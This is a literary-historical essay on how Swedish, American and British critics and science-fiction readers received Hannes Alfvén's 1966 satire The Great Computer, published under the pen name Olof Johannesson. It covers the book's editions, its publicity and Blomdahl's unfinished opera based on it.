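# How Critics and Science-Fiction Readers Received Hannes Alfvén's The Great Computer

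## The book, its pen name and its editions

*The Great Computer* is a short satirical novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén (1908–1995), who published it in Stockholm in 1966 under the pen name Olof Johannesson. It is a future history, a fictional historian's account of events that have not yet happened. The historian describes the rise of computers, a society that gave them more and more of its work, a collapse that killed most of humanity, and a recovery after which the machines could run without people. The novel has no hero, no dialogue and almost no scenes. The English text is 126 pages long.

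The book appeared under different titles, and its first readers did not know who had written it. Both facts affected how readers received it.

### Alfvén in 1966

When the book appeared, Alfvén held the chair of plasma physics at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm. Plasma is a gas that conducts electricity because its atoms have lost electrons. Stars are made of it, and thin plasma fills much of space. The scholarly biography *Alfvén, Hannes Olof Gosta* credits him with founding magnetohydrodynamics, the study of how conducting fluids behave in magnetic fields, and says he held minority views for most of his career. In 1939 the leading American geophysical journal rejected his theory of magnetic storms and auroras because it disagreed with the calculations of Sydney Chapman, the authority in the field. He proposed the waves that now bear his name in 1942, but physicists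 accepted them only in 1948. According to the biography, until he won the Nobel Prize in 1970, even scientists who used his work did not generally regard him as a leading innovator.

Anna Lundh's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay for the American magazine Triple Canopy, is the fullest account of how the book came about. Lundh writes that Swedes already knew Alfvén in 1966 for his plasma physics and cosmology, his part in the disarmament movement and his criticism of the country's energy policy. She was writing some 45 years later, and the point about energy policy needs some care. The quarrel recorded in the biography came in 1967, when Alfvén denounced Sweden's nuclear research programme for spending too little on peaceful fusion research. He then left the country and spent two months in the Soviet Union before settling in the United States. This happened too late for the first Swedish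 readers to have had it in mind, though British and American readers in 1968 could have, if they knew who had written the book.

### A story for a grandson

The idea came from Alfvén's daughter Inger, a sociologist and writer. Her five-year-old son, Gabriel, had grown tired of Winnie the Pooh, and she asked her father to write the boy a fairy tale, as A. A. Milne had done for Christopher Robin. Alfvén set to work at once, but his draft was, in Lundh's word, "useless". In it, two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society. The dialogue was flat, and the subject suited adults better than children.

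Inger told Alfvén that the characters in his draft did not work, and suggested that he drop the format and tell the story differently. He agreed. He remembered an old, unsuccessful German novel that looked back on events from the future, borrowed the device, and finished the book in a few summer months. The change left the book without characters, which later readers had to get used to.

KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén’s visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022), an announcement of an opera based on the book, gives a looser version of the same account, in which Alfvén meant the book as a bedtime story for his grandchildren. The two versions agree on the main point, but only Lundh gives the details, and she does not quote the draft itself.

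The pen name kept Alfvén's fiction separate from his scientific writing. He had never written science fiction before, and in Sweden it stood on the fringes of literature. He had read George Orwell and Aldous Huxley and, Lundh reports, disliked how carelessly such writers moved between science and science fiction, because readers could not easily tell which was which. SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof* shows that in 1966 the same publishing house also brought out his popular book on antimatter and cosmology, under his own name. His cosmology already struck colleagues as unorthodox, so he may not have wanted it associated with a comic history of the future, though nobody records him giving that as a reason.

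Alfvén's pen name, "Olof Johannesson", was a thin disguise. His second given name was Olof and his father's name was Johannes, so the pen name can be read as Olof, son of Johannes. It concealed his identity for a few weeks.

### What happens in the book

The historian in Alfvén's *The Great Computer* (1966), titled *The Tale of the Big Computer* in America, begins with the formation of the Earth. In this account, nature was trying to produce computers all along. Geology could concentrate the right minerals but could not assemble them, so nature had to take a detour through living things, and humans matter because they could finish the job. The first computer starts up in a laboratory that may once have been a stable, and the calendar runs from that microsecond. The machines then take over bookkeeping, factories, management, teaching, courts, hospitals and government. People stay at home and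 meet through the "teletotal", a combination of telephone, radio and three-dimensional television. They wear a small version, the "minitotal", on the wrist, and some have a pea-sized "neurototal" implanted that connects their nerves to the network. Then the network fails worldwide. Nobody knows how to get food, water or heat without it, and most people die within a year.

The survivors live on museum axes and old bicycles, and slowly get the computers running again. They also try to work out what went wrong. No theory is ever proved, but the popular ones blame human greed for power, and the new society removes humans from every important function as a precaution. Computers now repair computers, and later, groups of them linked into "supercomputers" build new ones from raw materials they mine themselves. By the historian's own time, people live in comfort and do nothing that a machine could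 not do better, and the supercomputers are calculating whether to keep them. Sentiment might count in their favour, since people kept some horses after the combustion engine arrived, and so might their value as insurance against another disaster. The opposing consideration is "whether our society can afford mankind". The historian awaits the answer with complete confidence and ends the book with "We shall all live happily ever after."

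Readers disagree about whether this historian is a computer or a human. Lundh thinks the ending shows that it is a computer, while SF Encyclopedia allows that a human may be writing. In Schlock Value's *The End of Man? by Olof Johannesson (Hannes Alfvén)* (2013), the blogger could not decide and supposed that Alfvén intended the ambiguity. Leif Handberg, who initiated the KTH opera, told Andersson in *The nuclear reactor that turned into an opera stage* (2023) that a reader does not know.

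The wording gives some support to each view. The historian says "we" throughout but refers to both humans and computers in the third person. "We" have had "a horrific experience" of men's incompetence as organisers, which sounds like a machine speaking, yet "all of us" have toured the ruins of the great cities, which sounds more human. The historian also mentions in passing that it had become difficult to tell whether a man or a computer had written a given work of history. The historian is probably a computer, but Alfvén avoided confirming it.

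### What a reviewer had to judge

A reviewer used to novels would have found no individual characters. The historian describes populations and institutions, and covers even the death of most of mankind in general terms in only a few pages.

The historian who narrates the book writes as if for an official report and approves of everything. In the automated "health factories", patients are the raw material and the cured are the finished product. The historian regrets the "waste products" but notes that they occur in any kind of manufacture. A convicted person who doubts the legal computer may inspect the tapes of the trial, each a mile long, and needs to find only one error to win a new hearing. The historian shows no sign of finding any of this funny, so readers must notice the comedy themselves, and those who miss it or tire of it are left with a dry chronicle. Schlock Value's blogger laughed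 at the chapters on government, but called the book "pretty dry" and was thankful that it was short.

The Great Computer is harshest on politicians. The historian explains that by the dawn of the computer age most people had stopped killing their neighbours, and only "gangsters, politicians, and soldiers" still did it. Governments lose power because ministers approve a new administrative computer without seeing from the wiring diagram that it will replace them. None of them can program, so they cannot undo it. The computer stands in a gilt frame with a crown on top and the inscription "H. M. Government Machine", and the former ministers may sign their names once on every mile of tape it produces. Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament. Since the computers always list the best proposal as No. 1, someone invents an "automatic voter", which votes yes to No. 1 and no to the rest. The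 historian counts this as a gain in freedom because anyone may switch the device off, whereas members of the old parliaments seldom dared to vote against their party.

The jokes about bureaucrats matter more to the argument, because one of them also explains the disaster. A growing class of reorganisation experts abolishes the workers, then the clerks, then the doctors and teachers, and then the managers and governments. With only each other left to abolish, the experts split into factions and fight for the central computers, in a war that may have lasted less than a second. A related theory cites Parkinson's Law, the observation that offices grow whether or not they have work to do, and holds that society stops once every citizen is a bureaucrat. Its followers call the collapse "the bureaucratic disaster".

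Some of the book's humour was local. The "unity school" is replaced by the "basic school" and then by the "nullity school", which teaches pupils only what they ask to learn. The first two names come from real stages of Sweden's post-war school reform, so Swedish parents would have caught the joke, but English-speaking readers probably would not.

It is hard to tell what Alfvén himself thought. The historian makes a serious-looking case against human government, the "Sociological Complexity Theorem", by comparing government to weather forecasting. Before computers, calculating a three-day weather forecast took more than three days, so the forecast came too late. In the same way, by the time people have studied a fast-changing society and agreed on a measure, the society has changed and the measure does harm. The historian argues that human brains are too slow, and that adding more of them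 does not help because they communicate by speech and writing. This reads like a physicist's sincere argument, and the plot both supports and undermines it. Computers do bring peace and plenty, but then the system they run fails more completely than any human government ever had. Two of the theories about the collapse involve no human villain. In one, a central computer accidentally cuts off its own power and cannot send the signal to correct the mistake. In the other, the network, while dealing with a small fault, diverts the machines that control the electricity supply.

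Later readers have interpreted the book differently. Lundh calls its position neither utopian nor dystopian, or else both at once. The blogger at Schlock Value decided that the real target was human folly, then wondered whether "computers are the problem after all". In a 2024 proposal on the funding site Manifund, a historian of technology at KTH reads the book as a warning that people could give up control step by step because machines are efficient and convenient, even if no machine is hostile. The text supports any of these readings. It is partly a satire with no stated moral, so reviewers who wanted to know whether Alfvén was for or against computers had to guess.

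### Editions and titles

| Year | Title | Publisher | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* | Albert Bonniers, Stockholm | Hardback, late autumn |
| 1968 | *The Tale of the Big Computer: A Vision* | Coward-McCann, New York | Hardback, 126 pages |
| 1968 | *The Great Computer: A Vision* | Victor Gollancz, London | Hardback, 126 pages |
| 1969 | *The End of Man?* | Award Books, New York | Paperback, 128 pages |
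| 1969 | *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* | Bonniers | Paperback, with artwork by Per Olof Ultvedt |
| 1987 | *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* | Pilgrim Press | Swedish reissue |
| 2016 | *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen* | Nilleditions | Swedish, illustrated |

Naomi Walford made the only English translation, and all three English-language editions use it. A German translation followed in 1970. According to the Manifund proposal, no publisher had reissued the book in English since the Award paperback.

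The titles set up rather different expectations. *Sagan* is the ordinary Swedish word for a fairy tale, so the Swedish title presents the book as one, and the closing "happily ever after" completes the form. *Datamaskin*, "data machine", was the normal word for a computer in 1966 but now sounds old-fashioned. The American hardback kept the word "tale" in its title, while the British edition used "vision" instead. The Award paperback used neither word and had a threatening title, and its back cover advertised a battle between humans and machines that is not in the book.

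Library records help correct occasional errors in the secondary sources. SF Encyclopedia's article calls the British edition *The Big Computer*, but its own checklist and the catalogue entries give the title as *The Great Computer*. One catalogue lists that edition under the physicist's real name, as Alfvén's *The great computer* (1968). Another lists it under his pen name, as Johannesson's *The great computer a vision* (1968), and credits Walford. The record for *The tale of the big computer* (1968) identifies the Coward-McCann volume as the first American edition. The Computer History Museum in California holds Johannesson's *The end of man?* (1969) in a collection of science-fiction novels and notes that it first appeared as *The Tale of the Big Computer*.

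The 1987 date for the Pilgrim Press reissue comes from the Manifund proposal. Andersson mentions an afterword by Alfvén in what she calls the new edition. Alfvén died in 1995, so he cannot have written it for the 2016 volume. It most likely first appeared in the 1980s reissue.

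## Swedish critics and the public, 1966 to 1968

Swedish readers suspected at once that Olof Johannesson was a pen name, and Alfvén's name came out after a few weeks. Reviews written before then would be the best evidence of how critics judged the book without knowing who wrote it, but later accounts preserve very little of them.

### Guessing at the author

According to Lundh, one critic noted that the author had mastered a wide range of science and history and treated it all with impeccable logic, and joked that such a writer must have come out of a computer laboratory. This was a compliment, at least to the author's learning and reasoning, and it continued the book's own joke about histories written by computers. It is unclear from Lundh's paraphrase whether the critic enjoyed the story or took its argument seriously.

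Lundh gives no name, newspaper or date for this review. She also quotes an unnamed critic who found the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation". That critic may have been American, so the remark may not be a Swedish opinion.

Johan Fredrikzon, a historian at KTH who almost certainly wrote the 2024 proposal on Manifund, describes "much speculation in national newspapers" about who had written such a strange story. (The attribution is based on the proposal's mentions of a 2013 podcast about the book and a doctoral dissertation on the digitalisation of Scandinavia, which match a 2013 item with the book's title and a 2021 thesis on early digitalisation in KTH's *Publications by Johan Fredrikzon*.) Neither Fredrikzon nor Lundh repeats any of the guesses, so it is unclear whether anyone had suggested Alfvén, or even a physicist, before his authorship became known.

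It is also unclear how Alfvén's name came out. Lundh reports a rumour, without giving a source, that the publisher, Bonniers, had leaked it to create interest in the novel. Bonniers did have a motive, since a well-known name could help to sell the novel and perhaps Alfvén's cosmology book too.

On the other hand, people may have learned who wrote the book without a leak. The pen name was easy to see through, and Alfvén was not especially careful with it. He gave a copy of the Swedish edition to Billy Klüver, a former student who had become an engineer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, and inscribed it with thanks for Klüver's thesis project, an animated film about electrons finished in 1954. Lundh, who saw the copy in 2009, dates the gift only to about twelve years after the thesis, so Alfvén may have sent it after the newspapers had named him.

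Gollancz gave a third version in 1968, writing on the inside flap of the British edition that the book had been so successful in Sweden that Alfvén "has lost his anonymity completely". This is publicity, and a publisher would naturally prefer it to a story about a leak. It also reverses the rumour, in which his name was revealed to make the book a success. Only a few weeks passed between publication and unmasking, so even then it would probably have been hard to tell which caused which. The newspapers could already write about a mysterious author, and the news that he was a famous physicist gave them a second story.

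### How large a success?

Lundh calls the book "an instant success" and connects this with its subject. Computers in 1966 were refrigerator-sized machines that read data from punched cards and filled whole laboratory rooms, and she describes them as almost mythical to the public. Few other books in Swedish explained with humor where computers were leading.

That is a reasonable explanation, but neither Lundh nor Fredrikzon gives a sales figure or a number of printings. There is better indirect evidence. The Royal Opera commissioned an adaptation within months, and the English translation and a Swedish paperback followed within three years. Publishers do not usually translate or reissue a book that has failed. By 1969, however, newspapers had covered the planned opera, and the paperback used artwork by the opera's designer, so some of the later demand may have come from the opera rather than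 from the first readers. The book was probably a success in its first months, though nobody has shown how large a success.

The claim about politicians is weaker. Fredrikzon writes in the Manifund proposal that the book ended up "stirring up debate among politicians and intellectuals" about the future of computing, and that growing concern about data and privacy interrupted this discussion in the early 1970s. He names no politician and cites no speech or date. He was also asking for money to republish the book, and further down the same page he says more modestly that it "did stir up a bit of dust". He has studied the period closely and may well have particular exchanges in mind, but the stronger claim is hard to accept without them.

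Swedish politicians argued about computers in these years, but the surviving examples concern buying and building them. In *Om datamaskiner*, a 1967 article in the journal Svensk Tidskrift, Gustaf Delin began by saying that computers had come to stay and would greatly affect life in the future. He then turned to American dominance of the industry. He estimated that Swedish public and private buyers would spend several billion kronor on computers over the next ten years, and wrote that the state purchasing agency seemed to favour IBM. He wanted the agency to reserve part of the market for Swedish makers such as Saab. He did not mention Alfvén's book, although his opening remarks on the future of computers gave him an easy opportunity.

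Parliament's appropriations committee dealt with similar questions the following year. The proposals before Statsutskottet (1968) included two identical motions asking for a state policy to develop the computer industry and for a board to run the fund that supplied computers to universities and researchers. One article and one committee paper cannot prove that politicians ignored the book, but they do show that the practical politics of computing was far removed from the book's supercomputers deciding whether to keep mankind.

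The wider argument began only afterwards. Between 1968 and 1970 the number of computer-related initiatives in parliament rose sharply. In 1970 the political scientist Jan Annerstedt and three co-authors published *Datorer och politik* ("Computers and Politics"), which accused the state and large companies, IBM above all, of using computers to strengthen their own power. That autumn a national census set off a dispute about personal data that led to the Data Act of 1973. Annerstedt was concerned with who controlled the machines, and the critics of the census with what the state knew about its citizens. The debates of the early 1970s mostly left out Alfvén's earlier question of whether people would still be in charge of anything. The clearest dated case of someone using his book to start a public discussion is from West Germany, where the computer scientist and politician Klaus Brunnstein did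 so in 1973.

Ordinary readers left even less evidence of their reactions. Klüver "loved" the book, his widow, Julie Martin, told Lundh in 2009. Martin herself thought it prescient, particularly about a worldwide power failure in a society where everything is connected. Klüver was close to an ideal reader, as a former student of Alfvén's and an engineer who spent much of the 1960s bringing artists and technicians together.

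No response from Swedish science-fiction fans has turned up, although *Raketsommar* (2006), an Uppsala doctoral thesis on science fiction in Sweden from 1950 to 1968, covers the period when the book appeared. There were probably few such fans. Science fiction "came very late to Sweden", according to SF Encyclopedia's *Sweden*, and Alfvén had no connection with the genre. His book reached the public through a large literary publisher and the national newspapers, and then an opera house.

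### Blomdahl's opera

Karl-Birger Blomdahl, one of Sweden's leading modernist composers and the music director of Swedish Radio, had the idea for the opera. He had already written one successful science-fiction opera, *Aniara*, based on Harry Martinson's long 1956 poem about a spaceship that carries eight thousand people away from a ruined Earth, loses its course and drifts into the unknown. Blomdahl read the poem the year it came out and wrote to Martinson to ask whether he could turn it into a libretto, according to Bonniers Konsthall's *Karl-Birger Blomdahl and Aniara*. The Royal Opera in Stockholm first performed *Aniara* on 31 May 1959, and the production went to Edinburgh that September. The opera used taped and electronic sounds, and one of its main characters operates the ship's artificial brain. Audiences at the time thought it important, perhaps as a foretaste of what opera would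 become, though that now seems something of an exaggeration, according to Opera Scotland's *Aniara*.

Blomdahl did much the same with Alfvén's book. In September 1966 he took part in *Visions of the Now*, a Stockholm festival of art and technology with talks on subjects such as "Technique of Living in the Future Society". His audiovisual piece *Altisonans* was the most talked-about Swedish contribution. He then had a heart attack, and Lundh thinks he most likely read the book in hospital. Soon after coming home, he wrote to Alfvén that the vision had "ignited" him and that he wanted to give it a "musical-scenographic-dramatic" form. He saw in it "an enormous potential for a new 'sound art'" and possibilities for language and stage pictures.

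In the passage Lundh quotes, Blomdahl responds as a composer who had been looking for a use for electronic sound, and he doesn't mention the book's jokes or politics. The features that make the book awkward as a novel suited him well. The story has no hero or dialogue, so it didn't need a love duet, and its historian, who speaks without feeling, could be a machine's voice.

Alfvén was more doubtful, because he distrusted the idea of showing the future on a stage. Blomdahl persuaded him that the result would be abstract and stylised, and Alfvén agreed on condition that he and his daughter Inger write the libretto together. Leif Handberg, who started the later KTH opera, told Andersson that Blomdahl had begun the libretto himself, but Lundh describes the Alfvéns' draft in some detail and is the better authority. Blomdahl invited the artist Per Olof Ultvedt to design the sets. The summer before,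 Ultvedt had helped Niki de Saint Phalle and Jean Tinguely build *HON* at Moderna Museet in Stockholm, a giant sculpture of a reclining woman that visitors entered between the legs, with a cocktail bar and a planetarium inside.

Blomdahl put the plan to Göran Gentele, the director of the Royal Opera, in a letter of 10 May 1967. Two days later Gentele's secretary typed a memo, marked "top secret", for the next board meeting. It listed a new opera by Blomdahl with a libretto by "professor Hannes Alfvén", gave the 1969–70 season for the premiere and ended with the word "Commissioned", although nobody had yet written any of the opera. The memo already used Alfvén's own name instead of his pseudonym, Olof Johannesson. The speed of the commission reflects Blomdahl's standing after *Aniara* more than the merits of the book.

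### From satire to news

The announcement came on 14 September 1967, at a press conference that Blomdahl had insisted on holding in KTH's Department of Plasma Physics. He and Alfvén had no music or text to present, which did not trouble Blomdahl, so they talked about the future instead. They said without sentiment that computers would relieve people of their chores and eventually of thinking, and Blomdahl said that he "would be pleased to be replaced by a supercomputer".

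In the book, this is the historian's opinion, and the reader has to notice that something is wrong with it. At the press conference, Alfvén and the composer, Blomdahl, told reporters much the same thing as a prediction. Blomdahl may have been joking with a straight face, in the spirit of the book, but a composer's hope that a machine would replace him was news whether or not he meant it. The setting also made the talk sound more like a forecast. Alfvén had used a pen name to keep his fiction apart from his science, but less than a year later he was discussing that fiction in his own department.

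The newspapers were delighted. Dagens Nyheter, the large Stockholm daily, ran the headline "Secret Book of Atomic Professor Makes the Opera Dust Swirl" and treated the project as proof that opera was not out of date. Asked whether opera was as dusty as people said, Gentele replied, "No, we work with computers!" He told another paper that the Metropolitan Opera in New York had invited the work for its American premiere. The headline is the closest thing to a dated Swedish press response in Lundh's account, and it does not mention the book's title. Dagens Nyheter was interested in the professor's secret, although it had been public since the previous winter, and in an old institution doing something modern.

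Blomdahl's plans gave reporters plenty to write about. Tape recorders would produce much of the sound, and cosmic radiation would partly control them, so that each performance would be different. He told the New York Times that electronic and recorded sounds would make up 50 to 60 per cent of the music, which he meant to "assault" the eyes and ears. Recordings of heartbeats from cardiac patients, including Blomdahl himself, and of brainwaves from a neurology clinic would represent "cultural diseases" such as stress. A large choir would sing scientific and technical phrases. There would be no arias and, he said, "no love, hate, good, hell, etc."

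Over the following months he gathered materials and recruited specialists while he waited for builders to finish the new Electronic Music Studio, where he intended to compose. Ludwik Liszka of the Kiruna Geophysical Observatory was to record magnetic storms and cosmic noise. A list of sounds for the history of civilisation ran from a sword striking a shield, through boiling water and a falling guillotine, to the washing machine and the atomic bomb. Ultvedt drew a "computer cathedral" and a "computer service station", which suggest that the sets would have kept some of the book's comedy. But Lundh's description of the libretto draft includes neither the ministers who sign away their power nor the automatic voter.

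The draft did keep Olof Johannesson, as narrator and only soloist. In 1968 Blomdahl was having Gunnar Fant of KTH's speech laboratory build the narrator a synthetic voice that would sound "futuristic", "unreal" and "unengaged". The anonymous critic of 1966 had joked that the author came from a computer laboratory.

Blomdahl finished his preparations in June 1968 and telephoned Alfvén to say that he was ready to compose. That evening he told his wife that he would begin the following week and finish the opera in two months, but he suffered a second, fatal heart attack before he had finished the sentence. Lundh dates this to Friday 14 July 1968, but 14 July was a Sunday that year. Opera Scotland gives 14 June, which was a Friday, so Lundh evidently got the month wrong.

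The Royal Opera never staged the work, and the opera that singers and robots performed at KTH in 2022 had a new score and libretto. Swedish obituaries of Blomdahl did not mention the project. Lundh's explanation is that the newspapers had announced it the year before and had heard nothing new since. When she searched Google for it some forty years later, she found nothing, and her first lead was a mention of a "computer opera" in a 1972 American music journal.

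## American and British reviewers and science-fiction readers, from 1968

American newspaper readers heard about the opera before they could buy the book in English. Two people are known to have reviewed the English translation when it came out in 1968: Harvey Gardner in the New York Times and Judith Merril in The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction. Gardner's review is known from Lundh's essay, and Merril's from magazine indexes. These sources don't show whether either reviewer liked the book.

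### The New York Times

Werner Wiskari, a Times correspondent who knew Sweden well, reported on the opera under the headline "Swede Is Writing Man's Last Song". Lundh does not date the article, but she groups it with the newspaper reports that followed the press conference of September 1967. She says it was mostly about Blomdahl's plans for the sound, including music based on molecular structures. She notes with some amusement that Wiskari wrote as if every reader would know Blomdahl and Alfvén, though to most Americans they were "obscure Scandinavians".

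The headline was gloomier than the book, which ends with mankind's fate undecided.

Gardner reviewed the American edition for the same newspaper some months later without knowing who Olof Johannesson was, and Wiskari wrote in to correct him. Lundh dates the letter to three months before Blomdahl's death, but she puts the death in July instead of June, so the letter could be from March or April 1968. The review must have come out before the letter.

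Gardner's mistake is easy to understand. "Olof Johannesson" probably looked like any other Swedish name to an American, and reviewers often work from proofs that come without the jacket. Or Coward-McCann, the American publisher, may have left Alfvén's name off the jacket, more than a year after the Swedish papers had printed it. Gardner would have found it hard to make the same mistake with the British edition, because its jacket revealed that Johannesson was Alfvén.

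Gardner is the only named reviewer who clearly read the book without knowing that a prominent physicist had written it. The Times reviewed a short translated satire by an apparently unknown Swede, which suggests that the book could get some attention in America without Alfvén's name. The evidence is slight, because an editor at the paper may have known more than Gardner did or remembered Wiskari's article. Gardner's opinion of the book would be much more useful, but Lundh does not report it. As Lundh describes it, Wiskari's complaint was about the author's identity, not Gardner's judgement.

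The letter also mentioned the opera, which Lundh thinks is probably why the Times obituary of Blomdahl listed an unfinished "second space opera" called "The Saga of the Super Computer". "Space opera" usually means an adventure story about spaceships, so the term makes a fair pun on *Aniara* but fits a satire about computers and bureaucrats badly. No English edition of the book ever had the title given in the obituary, so readers would have had trouble finding it.

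Gardner is the obvious candidate for the unnamed critic who called the style "as impersonal as an annual report of a corporation", since Lundh mentions no other English-language review. But the quotation could well be a translation, because she also quotes Swedish newspapers in English, and the phrase is a little stiff for an American journalist, who might have written "a corporate annual report".

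The critic may not have meant the line as a complaint, either. Lundh quotes it approvingly, in a sentence that also calls the storytelling innocent and logical. The comedy comes from the historian writing like a company secretary, and the critic had noticed this, but nine words are too few to tell whether the critic also found it funny.

### Judith Merril and the science-fiction magazines

Merril was one of the best-known critics in American science fiction. She had edited an anthology of each year's best stories since 1956, and she reviewed books for The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, a leading monthly in the genre. According to Harris, in *Judith Merril’s Take On Classic Science Fiction*, Aqueduct Press later collected much of this work, including 38 of her columns for the magazine, in *The Merril Theory of Lit'ry Criticism*.

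Author Wars, an online index of science fiction, lists Merril's review of *The Tale of the Big Computer* in the issue of June 1968. Her column ran from page 47 to 53, according to the list of contents in FantLab's *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, June 1968*. These entries show that she reviewed the book, but not what she thought of it.

They do show which other books she discussed with it. *Fantasy & Science Fiction*'s own index, *Stories (by date)*, gives the column's subject as "political & social criticism in sf". It lists four books and "1 more", which is almost certainly Alfvén's. The column covered five books in seven pages, so Merril had room for more than a brief notice of each, though she may have divided the space unevenly.

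The best known of the other four was Leonard Lewin's *The Report from Iron Mountain*, presented as the leaked findings of a secret government panel. The panel concludes, in the flat language of a policy study, that American society might not survive a lasting peace. Lewin did not publicly admit until 1972 that he had written it as a satire. *The Cassiopeia Affair* was a novel by Chloe Zerwick and Harrison Brown, a geochemist who, like Alfvén, campaigned for disarmament. Hayden Howard's *The Eskimo Invasion* was about a group of Eskimos who turn into a gentle, fast-breeding new species. The fourth was Thomas Morrill's *Let Us Reason Together*.

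Alfvén's book fits well with these others. Like Lewin's, it is a fake document whose author never admits to joking, and like Brown's, it was written by a scientist with political interests. Merril, or whoever later summarised her column for the index, grouped it with arguments about how people govern themselves rather than with stories about robots. That grouping is sensible, since the book's longest jokes are about ministers and reorganisation experts.

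Merril read far outside science fiction and looked for books like this Swedish satire from a general publisher, so her column alone does not show that the science-fiction community had adopted it. In May 1968 she covered novels by Mikhail Bulgakov and Miguel Ángel Asturias along with three art books, and in August she reviewed Don Fabun's *The Dynamics of Change*, a non-fiction book, beside Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*.

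Analog, a rival magazine with a more technical readership, reviewed similar books that month. Author Wars' *Analog Science Fiction -> Science Fact, June 1968* mentions *The Report from Iron Mountain* again, along with *The Snouters*, a solemn zoological treatise on an invented order of mammals that walk on their noses. The German zoologist Gerolf Steiner wrote it as Harald Stümpke. The notes mention only a few of the books in the Analog column, and Alfvén's is not among them. But they suggest that science-fiction reviewers in 1968 were used to invented documents, including one by a scientist using a pen name. A history without characters would have puzzled them less than it puzzled people who mostly read novels.

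The reactions of ordinary science-fiction readers are harder to trace. The May issue of Merril's magazine had printed readers' letters to her, including one criticising her reviews, but the index lists no such letters for June, July or August. The awards give a better idea of how readers and writers received the book. Neither the members of the World Science Fiction Convention, who vote for the Hugo, nor the professional writers who vote for the Nebula shortlisted *The Great Computer* for the best novel of 1968. Two other novels that Merril reviewed that year were shortlisted, R. A. Lafferty's *Past Master* for both awards and Dick's novel for the Nebula.

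The book did not become a favourite, but many of the voters had probably never seen a copy, so they need not have disliked it. The Coward-McCann edition was listed at $4.00, eight times the price of the magazine in which Merril reviewed it. Readers who followed the genre through magazines and cheap paperbacks most likely waited until 1969, when the book came out under another title and with a very different description.

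There were probably more reviews than these. Gollancz must have sent copies to the British papers, and the trade journals that American libraries relied on covered many new hardbacks. Any other reviews could be filed under either of the author's names and, by 1969, under any of three titles.

### What the publishers promised

The Gollancz edition cost 21 shillings, then about $2.50. Its jacket flap, which Lundh quotes, named Professor Alfvén, reported his success in Sweden, and called the book a "witty and sardonic comment upon our world".

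This prepared buyers well for the book by making clear that it was a comedy. Someone expecting a forecast could read a long way before suspecting a joke. The words "our world" also drew readers' attention to the 1960s rather than to whether the predictions would come true. Alfvén's surname probably meant little to most British readers in 1968, two years before his Nobel Prize. The word "Professor" probably did more to sell the book, since it suggested that the author understood the machines he was joking about.

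The flap also advertised the opera as "now being adapted in Sweden". Gollancz must have written this before the opera's composer, Blomdahl, died in June 1968, or before the news reached London.

Award Books, best known for the Nick Carter spy thrillers, published the American paperback in 1969. It renamed the book *The End of Man?* and gave it a back cover to match, which Schlock Value reproduces in full. The copy begins with "Panic broke out. The computers had stopped working!" and describes a world without heat, food or communication. It leaves open whether human error caused the breakdown or the computers planned it. Most of mankind dies, the machines learn to reproduce, and "the nightmare battle" begins between the few survivors and "The Big Computer".

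Schlock Value's blogger, who read this edition in 2013, complained that the back cover described "an entirely different book". That is a little unfair to Award, because the breakdown, the deaths and the dispute about the cause are all in the story. The new title, including its question mark, is also defensible.

The rest of the copy is misleading. The back cover presents the disaster as the whole plot, but the blogger estimates that it takes up about ten of some 120 pages. The copy also changes the order of events. In the book, the machines learn to build one another only after the survivors have repaired them. No one in the book fights the machines, and there is no single Big Computer.

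The book has no battle, and its argument depends on people giving up control without a fight. A reader promised a war will keep waiting for someone to resist, and may mistake the peaceful ending, which is the point of the satire, for a failure of plot. The copy also doesn't mention the book's humour or form, so someone who would have enjoyed a mock history of bureaucracy had no reason to pick it up.

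Nobody has recorded why Award chose this approach, but hostile computers were in fashion. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of the world. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened in the spring of 1968, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. *Fantasy & Science Fiction* printed two reviews of the film that August. A paperback publisher trying to sell a plotless Swedish chronicle would naturally have thought of such stories.

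Award's back cover does not mention Alfvén. The blogger had to look the book up to learn who Johannesson was, so the rest of the paperback cannot have made it obvious. Johannesson's identity was already public in America by 1969, because Wiskari had corrected the Times in a letter the year before. Award either did not know or did not think a Swedish physicist's name would sell a paperback. Of the three English-language publishers, only Gollancz is known to have used Alfvén's name to sell the book.

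Some of the paperbacks still reached readers interested in the social effects of computing. The copy of *The end of man?* in the Computer History Museum belonged to Abbe Mowshowitz, a computer scientist who wrote about the subject and collected novels on it.

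## Whether the book became a minor classic, and whether its author's name made it one

Alfvén won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970, and most people who have written about *The Great Computer* since then mention the prize. It cannot explain the attention the book received from its first readers, however. By late 1970, Bonniers had published the book twice, all three English-language editions were out, and the Royal Opera had commissioned an adaptation, whose composer had died. The German translation, published in 1970, is the only early edition that the prize could have influenced.

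### What the author's name did

The book did not need Alfvén's name to get reviewed. Lundh reports that some Swedish critics wrote about it when they knew only that "Olof Johannesson" was probably a pen name. Gardner did not know who Johannesson was when he reviewed the American edition in 1968. Merril's review, which Author Wars lists for June of that year, came more than two years before Alfvén's Nobel Prize. She may have known who the author was, but a Swedish plasma physicist's name would have meant little to most people who bought science-fiction magazines.

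Alfvén's name may have helped the book get published. Bonniers brought out his popular book on cosmology in the same year, so it almost certainly knew that he had written the novel. A large literary publisher might well have rejected a story without characters from an unknown writer. Nobody has described how Bonniers reached its decision, and the early reviews are evidence only of how the book was received after publication.

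After the first few weeks, it is impossible to separate Swedish interest in the book from interest in its author. Alfvén was already well known in Sweden, and in 1967 a Dagens Nyheter headline was about the secret book of an "Atomic Professor". Blomdahl is the best evidence that the text could win someone over by itself. According to KTH, a friend brought him a copy in hospital, and Alfvén at first refused to let him make it into an opera because he thought the book too abstract. Blomdahl knew by then who had written it, but his letter to Alfvén was about sound, language and stage pictures.

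English-language publishers had their best chance to sell the book on Alfvén's name just after he won the Nobel Prize. Award had issued the paperback only the year before and could have put "Nobel Prize winner" on a new cover, but neither Award nor anyone else reissued it. The prize therefore seems to have done nothing for the book in America and Britain.

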